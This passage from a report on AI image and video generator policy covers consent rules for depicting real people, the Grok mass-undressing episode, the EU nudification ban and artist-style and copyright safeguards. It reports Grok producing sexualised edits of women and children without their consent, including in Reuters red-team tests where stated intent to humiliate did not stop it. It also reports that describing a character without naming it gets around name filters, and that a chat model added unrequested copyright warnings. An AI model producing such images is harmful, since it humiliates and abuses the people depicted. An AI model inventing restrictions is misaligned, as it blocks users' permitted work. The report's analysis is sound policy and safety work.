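By 23 March 2026, OpenAI had loosened the opt-in. Users could upload photographs of family and friends and turn them into videos after attesting that they had the consent of everyone shown and the right to upload the picture (OpenAI, *Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). The person in the photograph no longer had to do anything, and might never learn of the video.

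OpenAI compensated by restricting what these videos could contain. The limits were stricter than those for cameos, by then renamed "characters", and stricter still for anyone who looked young. This makes sense because OpenAI knew much less about whether the people in an uploaded photograph had consented. Character owners could also add their own limits, such as ruling out embarrassing situations or major changes to their appearance.

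OpenAI announced the next day that it would close Sora, and the product ended on 26 April 2026. The reported reasons were commercial. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* describes a shortage of computing power, a shift of priorities towards business products and a new research focus on robotics. Downloads had also fallen by 45% by January. The disputes over likeness were not among the reported reasons, although AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) notes that OpenAI cracked down on depictions of public figures only after an outcry. The closure does not show whether a consent-based video app can succeed, and OpenAI published no figures on how often users attested falsely.

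### Current rules at OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and ByteDance

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for Images 2.5 contains no general rule on public figures and doesn't mention the opt-out. In the card, OpenAI says that convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual ones, violate its usage policies. The system checks an uploaded photograph and the prompt together for malicious edits. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, as of October 2025, also forbid some uses of a person's photorealistic image or voice without consent.

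OpenAI counts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a mixed category with religious figures and attempts to break the safeguards. In that category, 1.64% of test prompts led to an unsafe picture with Sunburst. The card gives no separate result for real people.

Google is stricter with public figures, at least for businesses that build on its models. Google Cloud's "Celebrity" filter checks both prompts and finished images for photorealistic depictions of celebrities. For the video model Veo, Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* describe a similar block on prominent people, with an allowlist for approved projects. In *Request for Allowlist*, a post on Google's developer forum, the makers of the video platform CineMake.ai complained that the filter often mistakenly blocked characters their users had invented.

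Google's consumer app has a narrower version of the cameo. *Gemini Omni*, Google's page about the video model that replaces Veo in the app, describes avatars that look and sound like the user and that only the user can put in videos, so the question of what a friend may do with somebody's face doesn't arise. But users can upload their own photographs instead of using an avatar, and those photographs may show other people.

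The *Community Guidelines* of Midjourney, a popular image generator, do not require consent from the people depicted. They forbid pictures of any real person, whether or not that person is famous, if somebody could use them for harassment, defamation or other harm. They also forbid inflammatory images of public figures and any image meant for a political campaign. The rules therefore allow a flattering portrait of a president but may forbid a biting one, which makes them poorly suited to satire.

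ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, restricted what users could do with photographs of real people within days of releasing the video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Pan Tianhong, who founded the technology outlet MediaStorm, had uploaded a photograph of his face and got a video with a voice almost identical to his own, though he had supplied no recording. The model had presumably learned his voice from existing footage. ByteDance suspended the feature, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). Early testers also reported that they could no longer upload photographs of real people, and ByteDance didn't explain the change, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026).

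ByteDance kept restrictions on making videos from real faces when it added Seedance 2.0 to its video editor, according to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026). It has since made an exception for people who verify their identity. The reseller APIYI says the newer Seedance 2.5 has the same rule, and warns that the system may also treat a realistic AI-generated face as a possible real person.

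### The powerful and everyone else

The case for free depiction is that criticism shouldn't need its target's permission. Jang's argument that AI company staff should not decide what others create supports this view, and Willison (2025) wrote that her point resonated with him. Politicians have the most to gain from blocking unflattering pictures, and an opt-in gives them a veto. Family control can extend that veto past death, since a dictator's heirs might object to an accurate film about his crimes as readily as King's family objected to a fake depiction of a theft.

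Those who favour control focus on the person depicted. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said of Meta's feature that people should not wake up to find their face had become "raw material for someone else's AI experiment". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's executive director, objected to leaving enforcement to those affected, saying that rightsholders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News, 2025). Actors also sell the use of their face and voice, so they can lose work to a free copy, even a flattering one.

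The two arguments mostly apply to different pictures. Branch was defending people with ordinary Instagram accounts, who hold no power that anyone needs to satirise. The free-speech argument is strongest for pictures of officeholders, and it doesn't depend on realism. A drawing of a president asleep at his desk makes its point without persuading anyone that he slept. A realistic video of the same scene may persuade people that he did, and the case for protecting it as speech is weaker when viewers can't tell that it is satire.

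A reasonable default would therefore allow recognisable drawings of people in power and require consent for realistic video, especially if it includes a voice. Google's filter comes close to this, since it covers only photorealistic depictions. This rule would still block some good work, including realistic reconstructions for history lessons and satire that depends on looking real. A developer could fairly safely exempt long-dead figures, but exempting satire is harder because anyone can claim that a fake is satire.

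### What consent checks can establish

A photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to a particular use. A woman, her agent and a former partner who is stalking her can all upload the same file, and closer analysis of the image won't reveal which of them sent it or what she agreed to. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, another post on Google's forum, a company building a video service said the filter blocked it from depicting an artist even though it had the artist's signed licence. An allowlist can solve that case because a person can read the contract.

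A chat model can ask whether the person in a photograph agreed to be depicted, but it can't check the answer, so better chatbot training wouldn't help much. Developers have to get evidence of consent from outside the conversation, and some of their methods provide more of it than others.

**Attestation** records a user's claim to have the depicted person's consent. It reminds honest users to ask first, and it gives the developer a clear reason to suspend a user who lied. It doesn't stop users from lying, and it has the same weakness as an opt-out, because the developer may learn of a lie only if the person depicted finds the video and complains.

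**Face matching** compares two pictures and estimates whether they show the same person. A developer can use it to check whether a new photograph shows someone who has already enrolled, but not whether that person wants to appear in this video. It is far more reliable for this check than for enforcing an opt-out list, which requires thousands of comparisons instead of one.

**Identity checks** establish that the person depicted took part. *Seedance 2.0 Real Human*, a guide from ComfyUI, whose software gives access to the model, describes ByteDance's check. The user uploads a portrait and gets a link. The person in the portrait opens the link and completes a "liveness" check, which takes less than a minute and is meant to show that a live person is in front of the camera. Google has users record themselves speaking a series of numbers before it creates an avatar, according to eWeek's *Google's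 Gemini Omni Wants to 'Create Anything' From AI Video Prompts*. If the numbers are unpredictable, an impostor can't pass by playing an old recording of the person.

These checks are much stronger than a ticked box, but they show only that someone agreed once, not that they still agree. After the first check, ByteDance issues an identifier for the verified person. When a user enters it with new photographs or videos of that person, ByteDance only compares the faces. An actor who completes the check for one advertisement may not realise that it could also cover the next. Somebody could also complete it under pressure from a partner or employer. The check also excludes people who can't take part, so a widow can't use it to animate a photograph of her late husband, even if she is sure he would have liked it.

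Sora's cameo feature handled later uses better because people chose who could use their likeness, saw what others made with it and could withdraw permission. But withdrawing permission couldn't remove a video that somebody had already downloaded and posted elsewhere.

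## Sexualised edits of real photographs: the Grok case and the law

For about two weeks around New Year 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress others in photographs. The European Union responded with a ban that applies to both suppliers and users of such tools.

### From the launch to the first limits

xAI already allowed adult content. Its generator, Grok Imagine, had a "spicy mode" for it, according to Fortune (2026). On 29 December 2025, X presented its users with a feature for altering real photographs, as The Independent reports. Anyone could ask Grok's public account to change a picture that somebody else had posted, and Grok would post the result for everyone to see. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

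Grok posted over 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). Users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually. Some of the women were famous and others were ordinary users of the site. According to Indicator, Grok also put a Holocaust survivor in a swastika bikini.

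X at first put the responsibility on its users. A spokesperson told TechSpot that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". On 9 January (8 January according to the Times), X restricted the feature to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but Futurism points out that people who paid could still use it to undress anyone.

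On 14 January, X announced technical limits to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". DW reports that the limits applied to paying users too. X promised to block Grok from generating new pictures of this kind only in places where they were illegal. The rules also differed between Grok's public account and the Grok tab on X, which Gizmodo called "pretty confusing".

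### What Grok still produced afterwards

The limits worked best on images the public could see. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found people in minimal attire in about half of a sample of Grok's images from late December, and in fewer than 10% by 13–14 January. X announced its technical limits only on 14 January, so much of the fall must have come from the earlier paywall or from safeguards X introduced before the announcement.

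Grok's website and app could still produce full nudity and sexual acts. A reporter for The Verge uploaded photographs of himself, and Grok undressed him for free on the app, the website and X's chatbot tab, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. He didn't need an account on the website. On X, Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

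For Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave Grok prompts that imitated real abuse. According to Malwarebytes' summary, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round (82%) and 29 of 43 in the second (67%). In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporter had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or that the picture would humiliate them. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, which shows that such requests could already be blocked. The reporters chose the prompts to be abusive, so Grok's rates don't apply to ordinary requests.

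In June 2026, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, and xAI removed the ones it had identified, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

### Counting the pictures

The two best-known estimates, from the Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, differ by more than a million images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's main figures, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the CCDH's definition.

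| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 31 December – 8 January | 29 December – 8 January | 25 December – 1 January |
| Images in total | 4.4 million | 4.6 million | no total |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone, including photorealistic people in swimwear | People in minimal attire |
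| Share | at least 41% | 65% | about half |
| Estimate | 1.8 million | 3.0 million | none |

Sampling error can't explain the gap. The CCDH classified 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, and a random sample of that size should be accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 images in the overall estimate.

Much of the gap probably comes from whom each group counted. The Times counted only women, while the CCDH also included men and children. The Independent reports that the CCDH counted almost two million images showing women. If that is right, the two analyses nearly agree on the number of images of women.

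Under the CCDH's definition, a photorealistic picture of a person in swimwear is sexualised whatever the pose, so an ordinary beach scene counts. The Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. Its article links to OpenAI's moderation service, which was presumably the second model. An earlier version of that service caught fewer than half of the unsafe pictures in the LlavaGuard researchers' test, so the Times may well have missed some sexual pictures.

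The effect of such mistakes is easy to calculate:

true share = share flagged × precision / recall

If a model flags 41% of the pictures, and 95% of those are sexual, but it finds only 70% of all the sexual ones, the true share is 0.41 × 0.95 / 0.70, or about 56%. Ordinary labelling errors alone could therefore account for more than half of the gap between 41% and 65%. The CCDH also used AI, although its spokesperson described the sample as "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Both descriptions can be true if people checked the model's labels.

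The estimate for children is much less certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images that probably showed children and scaled this up to 23,338. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age could widen it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That goes further than the evidence, because 23,338 is a central estimate and the category includes images of children in swimwear, which may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. Of the sexualised images of children in the sample, 29% were still on X on 15 January.

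None of these figures is a count of non-consensual images alone. The CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people Grok had invented. Musk's picture of himself, an invented woman on a beach and a stranger's edit of a schoolgirl's selfie would each count as one image. Indicator reports that the detection company Copyleaks tried to count only non-consensual images, and conservatively estimated about one a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December. The CCDH's figure works out at 190 sexualised images a minute. The two are hard to compare because Copyleaks's estimate covers the first day of the surge and the CCDH's is an average over eleven days.

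The true number of non-consensual images on X is therefore unknown, but it was certainly very large, since the Times describes users flocking to the site to have other people's photographs altered. All three counts also leave out anything people made privately in the app and on the website, where the limits were weakest.

### Missing rules, broken rules and public replies

The surge involved all three of the failures that can separate a system's behaviour from what its developer should want.

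X had no clear rule for the most typical request, which was to put a woman in a bikini. When it announced the January limits, X said it still had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, nudity without consent and "unwanted sexual content", according to The Record. A picture of a woman in a bikini isn't nudity, and it's debatable whether it counts as "sexual content". X had to add a rule about revealing clothing, and Grok then produced leotards. Any list of garments will leave some out, so a rule could instead cover any edit that shows more of a real person's body than the original photograph did. That would also block a swimmer who wants to see herself in a new swimsuit, unless the system could establish that the photograph was hers.

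Other rules existed and Grok broke them. X's "zero tolerance" covered sexualised images of children and nude pictures of people who hadn't agreed to them from the beginning. The Reuters tests are particularly damaging because the reporters told Grok that the person in the photograph hadn't consented, which a chat model normally can't tell. Recognising a stated intention to harm somebody is an ordinary task for a chatbot, and existing refusal training handles it well.

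Vergnolle argues that these weren't accidents, and that Grok's safeguards were "removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". She cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If she is right, some outputs that seemed to break Grok's rules were close to the intended behaviour. Grok's spicy mode shows that xAI wanted it to produce sexual content, but not that the company wanted it to undress strangers.

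The scale came mainly from the design of the product. The victim's photograph was already on X, so nobody had to find or upload it. Grok posted the result publicly, where it could humiliate the person shown and give other users the idea. The number of images rose fourteenfold around the time of Musk's posts and fell sharply when X began to charge. There is no sign that the generator changed either time. The app and website could produce worse pictures, but the surge happened on X. Imran Ahmed, who runs the CCDH, told the Times that no earlier undressing tool had been so widely available, so easy to use or so closely tied to a large platform.

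A better-behaved model would also have prevented the surge, since it could refuse ten million requests as easily as ten. But a developer that isn't sure its model will refuse doesn't need progress in alignment to limit the damage. It can change the product, for example by letting people edit only their own photographs or by sending edits to the user privately. Private delivery would make it much harder, though, for victims and researchers to discover what images were being made.

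### The EU ban on nudification tools

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. One covers child sexual abuse material, and the other covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

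A company may not put a system on the EU market if producing such material is its purpose. This covers dedicated "nudify" apps. The ban also covers a general-purpose system like Grok if both of these are true:

- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

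The regulation's introductory notes give data cleaning, refusal training, guardrails on prompts, content filters and the detection of abuse as examples of safeguards. Developers already use much the same techniques. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A warning to users, X's first response, wouldn't be enough, because the company has to plan for foreseeable misuse.

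The AI Act's prohibition is narrower for those who use these systems. It applies only when their purpose is to produce the forbidden material, so producing it by accident isn't a violation. The Act also doesn't regulate purely personal use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate would be dealt with under criminal law instead.

Here is how the ban on intimate material would apply to some examples:

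| Picture, made without the person's consent | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A photograph of a real woman, edited to show her naked | Yes |
| The same photograph, edited to put her in an ordinary bikini | No, because no intimate parts are exposed |
| An existing nude photograph, edited to be more explicit | Yes |
| An existing nude photograph with a new background | No, because the exposure stays the same |
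| A cartoon of a naked politician with an impossible body | No, because it isn't realistic |
| A realistic nude of an invented person | No, because nobody is identifiable |

The ban leaves out what was probably the most common kind of Grok picture (second row), even though the Grok scandal gave the ban much of its urgency. It would presumably cover some of the pictures the CCDH describes, such as women wearing only dental floss or transparent tape, because the law covers exposed breasts and buttocks.

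Systems meant for intimate pictures can remain legal if the people pictured consent. Their developers need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent, so a ticked box is unlikely to be enough. Consent must also be specific to the picture. A single identity check that allows any later use of a person's face, like ByteDance's, would probably not meet that requirement.

Whether the developer of an openly released model is in breach depends largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Retraining the model to restore a concept that the developer erased probably qualifies. Deleting a separate output filter may not, because it takes very little work, so a developer that relies on such a filter could be in breach. Under the regulation, corrective measures should be reasonable given how the developer released the system. The text mentions open-source releases here,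 apparently because nobody can recall published weights.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two is the maximum (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudify app with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €70,000, so removal from the market may be the bigger threat.

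### Investigations and laws in Britain and the United States

British law has mostly dealt separately with the person who makes a picture and the platform that spreads it. In England and Wales, it is a crime to share an intimate image without consent, including a faked one, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create such a fake of an adult or ask somebody else to create one. Ofcom, the media regulator, oversees platforms. It opened an investigation into X over Grok in January 2026 and could fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Its latest update on the Grok investigation,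 published on 14 October, also covered X's handling of hate and terrorist content (Ofcom, 2026).

Jess Asato, a Labour MP, is trying to hold Grok's developer, xAI, responsible for sexualised images of her, which users had Grok make after she criticised Musk and the chatbot. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reports that she sued xAI in June 2026 for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. In July she also asked the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from creating manipulated images of her. Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible.

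xAI could comply with such an order in two ways. It could compare every uploaded face with hers, which would work like an opt-out list with one name on it, and would run into the usual problems of such lists if thousands of people won similar orders. The alternative is to block sexualised edits of everybody. That needs no list, protects people who can't afford a lawsuit, and would be the better result even if only one person had asked for it.

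In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, and explicitly covers realistic fakes. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The act doesn't require generators to refuse anything, and the 48 hours can't start until someone finds the image. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, criticised X's January limits on similar grounds, saying they delivered protection only "after the abuse has already occurred". The CCDH found that after X took down some posts, the images were still available at their direct web addresses.

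Three Democratic US senators also asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Neither company had removed Grok when the CCDH published its estimate later in January, although both prohibit such apps and had removed similar ones from other developers, as Engadget notes.

### Objections to the EU ban

Critics can fairly call "reasonable and adequate" a vague standard, since it includes no number. When OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual content, 0.52% of them still led to an unsafe picture. The regulation doesn't specify whether that is low enough, or how hard a tester should have to try. But a fixed number would depend on the test prompts, and a fixed list of techniques would soon be out of date. The comparison with the state of the art at least gives regulators something to measure. If three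 competitors refuse a set of prompts and a fourth system complies with 82% of them, its safeguards are plainly inadequate. The word "reproducible" also gives some protection to a developer whose system fails only once.

The regulation permits anatomical simulations and mammograms with the patient's consent, and lets doctors proceed without it in an emergency when the patient can't give it. The ban doesn't cover virtual fitting rooms for clothes if they don't expose intimate parts or if the customer consents. Where national law allows it, the regulation recognises red-teaming for child abuse material as a legitimate reason to use a system. It has no similar exception for intimate images of adults, although testers can use pictures of themselves, as The Verge's reporter did.

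Art is a harder case because the regulation has no general exception for it, although cartoons and other unrealistic nudes are left out. A photorealistic nude of a sitting prime minister is illegal without consent, even if an artist makes it as satire and labels it clearly. The EU argues that the ban is a justified limit on free expression because it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people. That seems good enough for this kind of picture, since an artist can make the same point with a drawing, while the victim of a realistic fake has no comparable alternative. The greater danger to lawful art is probably that developers will block far more than the law requires, because they face no fine for wrongful refusals.

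Arguably, the EU didn't need a new law, because the Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission is investigating X under that act. Ireland's data protection authority is examining whether X had a lawful basis for processing the personal data involved and built in suitable protections, and the British authority has opened its own inquiry, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. Data protection law has a clear advantage over the ban because it doesn't depend on how much skin a picture shows, so it could cover the bikini edits.

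Michael McNamara, who co-led the bill through the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty until now". He has a point about small nudify apps, which don't have to report on risks because they are not large platforms. Vergnolle's case is stronger for Grok on X, because the authorities already had powers and many of the same people must enforce the new ban. The Commission will supervise AI systems that are part of very large platforms, and will start from the same kind of risk report that left Grok out. National authorities will supervise many of the others. A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

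## Imitating artists' styles and copyrighted characters

A user might ask a generator for a harbour in the style of a living illustrator, a harbour that looks like a scene from a Studio Ghibli film, or Nintendo's Mario standing on the quay. Copyright usually protects only Mario, although people often call all three copying. Developers therefore can't simply take their rules on style from the law, and OpenAI's rules have changed from one product to the next.

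### What copyright protects

Copyright gives the creator of a work control over copies of it. The US Copyright Act excludes ideas and methods, and styles are generally unprotected too. Otherwise, the first Cubists could have charged later painters for using their style. A painter can stop people from copying her picture of a harbour, but not from painting a different harbour with the same loose brushwork and violet shadows.

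A character gets more protection than a style because it has fixed features that people recognise from one picture to the next. A new picture of Mario can infringe Nintendo's copyright even if Nintendo never drew him in that pose. This protection expires. The 1928 version of Mickey Mouse entered the public domain in the United States in 2024, though later versions didn't, so a filter that blocks every version of Mickey Mouse is stricter than the law.

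Training raises a separate question, because a developer has to copy pictures to train a generator, whatever it later produces. An artist may have no claim against someone who generates a picture in her style but still have one against the company that copied her work.

In the United States, that claim depends largely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. One factor is the effect on the market for the original work. An expert interviewed for GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* called the fair use question "very much open". He thought a developer's defence could weaken if the developer optimised and marketed a model to produce high-quality imitations of a particular author.

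A developer therefore has a legal reason to restrict styles that copyright doesn't protect, since refusing to imitate named artists makes it easier to argue that the generator isn't a substitute for them. The reason OpenAI gives is instead that imitating artists has raised important concerns in the creative community, whose members are also potential customers.

### How the rule changed between policy and product

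OpenAI has described its rule on artists' styles in three system cards, and the leaked instructions for DALL·E 3 contain another version.

| Source | Whose style the rule restricts | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 system card (October 2023) | Living artists | Refuse, with a blocklist of names |
| Leaked DALL·E 3 instructions (2023) | Artists whose last work is less than 100 years old | Replace the name with a description |
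| Sora system card (December 2024) | Living artists | Rewrite the prompt |
| 4o image generation system card (March 2025) | Living artists | Refuse |

The two DALL·E 3 versions differ on Picasso, who died in 1973. OpenAI's system card illustrates its section on artists' styles with a picture made from the prompt "A Picasso-inspired cat with abstract features and bright, bold colors." The leaked text published by The Decoder, if genuine, shows that ChatGPT was instructed not to imitate artists such as Picasso.

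Instead of refusing, ChatGPT now had to replace the artist's name with three adjectives for the style, an artistic movement or era, and the artist's main medium. A request for a Picasso harbour might become "a fragmented, angular, bold harbour, Cubist, oil on canvas". Another rule in the same text covered any "creative professional or studio", with no time limit. Read literally, it applied to Van Gogh, whom the 100-year rule explicitly allowed.

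OpenAI hasn't explained the 100-year limit, but rough dates are enough to apply it. A rule about living artists would require current information about who is still alive, which a language model may lack because its training data ends at some point in the past. The limit also leaves a margin beyond copyright, which in many countries lasts for 70 years after the creator's death. However, it restricts users such as an art teacher who wants to show a class how Frida Kahlo might have painted their school.

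For Sora, OpenAI kept the narrower policy and enforced it by rewriting prompts. It noted that artists have always built on one another's styles, and presented the restriction as a conservative response to some creators' concerns. For 4o image generation, it went back to refusing requests and again called its approach conservative.

So under nearly the same policy, one product would refuse a request to imitate an illustrator and another would produce a picture. How closely the picture resembled the illustrator's work would depend on how well the rewritten description captured that work.

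### The Studio Ghibli case

OpenAI launched 4o image generation on 25 March 2025. Within days, people had used it to turn selfies, family photographs and memes into pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company that Hayao Miyazaki co-founded. The University of Sydney's *ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli-style images show its creative power* (2025) describes the style as having a soft pastel palette. Sam Altman posted a Ghibli-style portrait of himself on X, and OpenAI largely encouraged the trend, according to Fortune (2025).

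Miyazaki was 84 at the time, and OpenAI had just promised to refuse requests for living artists' styles. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, also said the company's policies prevented images that "directly mimic any living artists' work", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update*.

OpenAI said it blocked the styles of individual living artists but permitted "broader studio styles". The leaked DALL·E 3 instructions were stricter and would have required ChatGPT to remove Ghibli's name. A Mashable report reposted by Tech Trends Global (2025) found that ChatGPT refused to turn an uploaded picture into a "Hayao Miyazaki-style" animation. OpenAI didn't answer Mashable's questions about whether it had a licence from Ghibli or had trained on its films.

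Even the permission for studio styles didn't work consistently. In tests for The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, some requests for Ghibli-style pictures succeeded and others produced a copyright warning. The article suggests that the chat model may have generated these warnings by itself, without OpenAI intending a restriction. That is plausible, since language models are trained on a lot of text about copyright and may apply rules their developers never wrote. A user who got the warning could reasonably have mistaken it for OpenAI's policy.

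There is a reasonable case for treating studios differently from individual artists. Hundreds of people work on an animated film, and a studio can contain several styles. At Studio Ghibli, for example, Isao Takahata made *The Tale of the Princess Kaguya* in sketchy lines and pale washes that look little like Miyazaki's films. An illustrator who lives on small commissions also has more to lose from free imitations than a company that sells films.

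But the pictures people made in March 2025 didn't look like *Princess Kaguya*. The Associated Press's *ChatGPT's Viral Studio Ghibli-Style Images Highlight AI Copyright Concerns* (2025) called the look the "distinct style of Ghibli founder Hayao Miyazaki". When a studio's look is so closely identified with one living person, blocking his name but allowing the studio's gives him very little protection, so an artist can lose protection by founding a successful company.

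A developer could test for this by running the same prompt once with the studio's name and once with the artist's. If people can't tell the two sets of pictures apart, the same rule should apply to both names. OpenAI's distinction is reasonable for a studio whose look doesn't belong to any one artist.

The trend also showed that artists can have reasons to object besides lost income. In one example that GZERO Media discusses, the White House's X account posted a cartoon on 28 March in the same style, showing a crying Dominican woman whom immigration officers had arrested. People associate a style with its creator, and a generator lets anyone use that style for a message the creator may detest. The fair use factor about markets doesn't address that harm.

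### Whether removing a name removes the style

OpenAI's refusals and rewrites all react mainly to names, so their value depends on how much a name contributes to the picture. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) measured this by generating pairs of pictures with the same prompt and the same starting static, but with the artist's name removed from one prompt. The researchers then compared the two using CLIP, which represents a picture's content as numbers:

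similarity = cos(e₁, e₀)

Here e₁ represents the picture made with the name and e₀ the one made without it. A similarity close to 1 means the name changed little. In every generator they tested, similarity was lower for simple prompts than for complex ones, so a name has more influence on "a harbour" than on a paragraph about a harbour. This suggests that a name matters less in products that expand short prompts before generation. Some of the difference may arise because a long prompt fixes more of the content in both pictures, even if the name changes the style.

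An artist's name can change a picture without making it resemble the artist's work, so the researchers also averaged the numbers for each artist's real works and compared the generated pictures with that average. How closely they matched depended on the generator, so a developer can't assume that a blocklist made for one generator suits another. Naming several artists in one prompt weakened the effect of each.

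CLIP measures style poorly, however. *EGLOCE* (2026), which presents a method for suppressing unwanted concepts, reports only limited improvement on artists' styles and attributes this to CLIP, which captures what a picture shows but is "largely blind" to the fine textures that make up a style. Steering a picture away from an artist's name can therefore lower its CLIP score without changing the style in any way a person would notice. A developer who relied on CLIP alone could wrongly conclude that its safeguards work.

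To get a better measure, *EGLOCE* used ChatGPT 5.1 to judge whether each picture matched the intended artist. It also measured how far the pictures had moved from the originals, using LPIPS, a score designed to reflect perceived difference. It applied both measures to other artists, whose styles should have stayed the same, because a generator that drew everything in one bland style would otherwise pass perfectly. ChatGPT's judgements may still favour famous artists, whose work it recognises most reliably.

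*From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) argues that erasing artists from a generator's weights is poorly suited to styles, because a style shares visual features with many others. Its method, CAPE, leaves the weights unchanged and acts only when someone requests a protected style, so a user who asks for a harbour in that style should still get a harbour. If CAPE relies on the artist's name to detect these requests, though, it won't act when a user describes the style instead.

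Descriptions are an even bigger problem for characters. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) reports that the two keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. A description works like a name when nearly everything that matches it in the training data is the same character. By the same logic, "Cubist, angular, bold" probably gets closer to Picasso than any three adjectives get to an illustrator who belongs to no movement. The leaked DALL·E 3 rule may therefore have prevented imitation of little-known artists more effectively than imitation of the most famous ones.

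The paper found that rewriting prompts alone was not enough to keep characters out of pictures. Rewriting changed one-word prompts most, turning "Mario" into "a fictional character inspired by the world of classic video games". That phrase doesn't mention the moustache or the red cap, but a generator can easily add them.

The researchers got better results by adding negative prompts, which tell a generator what to avoid. In a diffusion model, the estimate for the negative prompt usually takes the place of the estimate without a prompt in the guidance formula:

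ε̃ = ε(z, n) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, n)]

Here c is the user's prompt and n is the negative prompt. Suppose the noise estimate at some point in the picture is 0.25 with "videogame, plumber", 0.28 with "Mario" and 0.20 with no prompt. At a weight of 8, ordinary guidance gives 0.60. With "Mario" as the negative prompt, the result is 0.28 + 8 × (0.25 − 0.28) = 0.04. This is below the no-prompt estimate, so the picture moves away from what the two prompts have in common.

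The negative prompts combined keywords with either the character's name or the phrase "Copyrighted character". The researchers chose the keywords by a language model's ranking, by similarity of meaning, or by how often they occurred alongside the name. To write a negative prompt for a specific character, the system must recognise that "videogame, plumber" refers to Mario, which a chat model could do. Prompts that describe a character without naming it are therefore one of the problems where language models can help the generator most.

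The other defence is to check the finished picture, which works better for characters than for styles. A filter can look for a red cap with an M on it, but nobody can specify how violet a shadow must be to count as a particular painter's style. For the first Sora, OpenAI adapted one of its GPT models to identify third-party material, and gave it prompts, uploads and finished videos together. Some matches are harmless, such as a branded drinks can in a realistic street scene.

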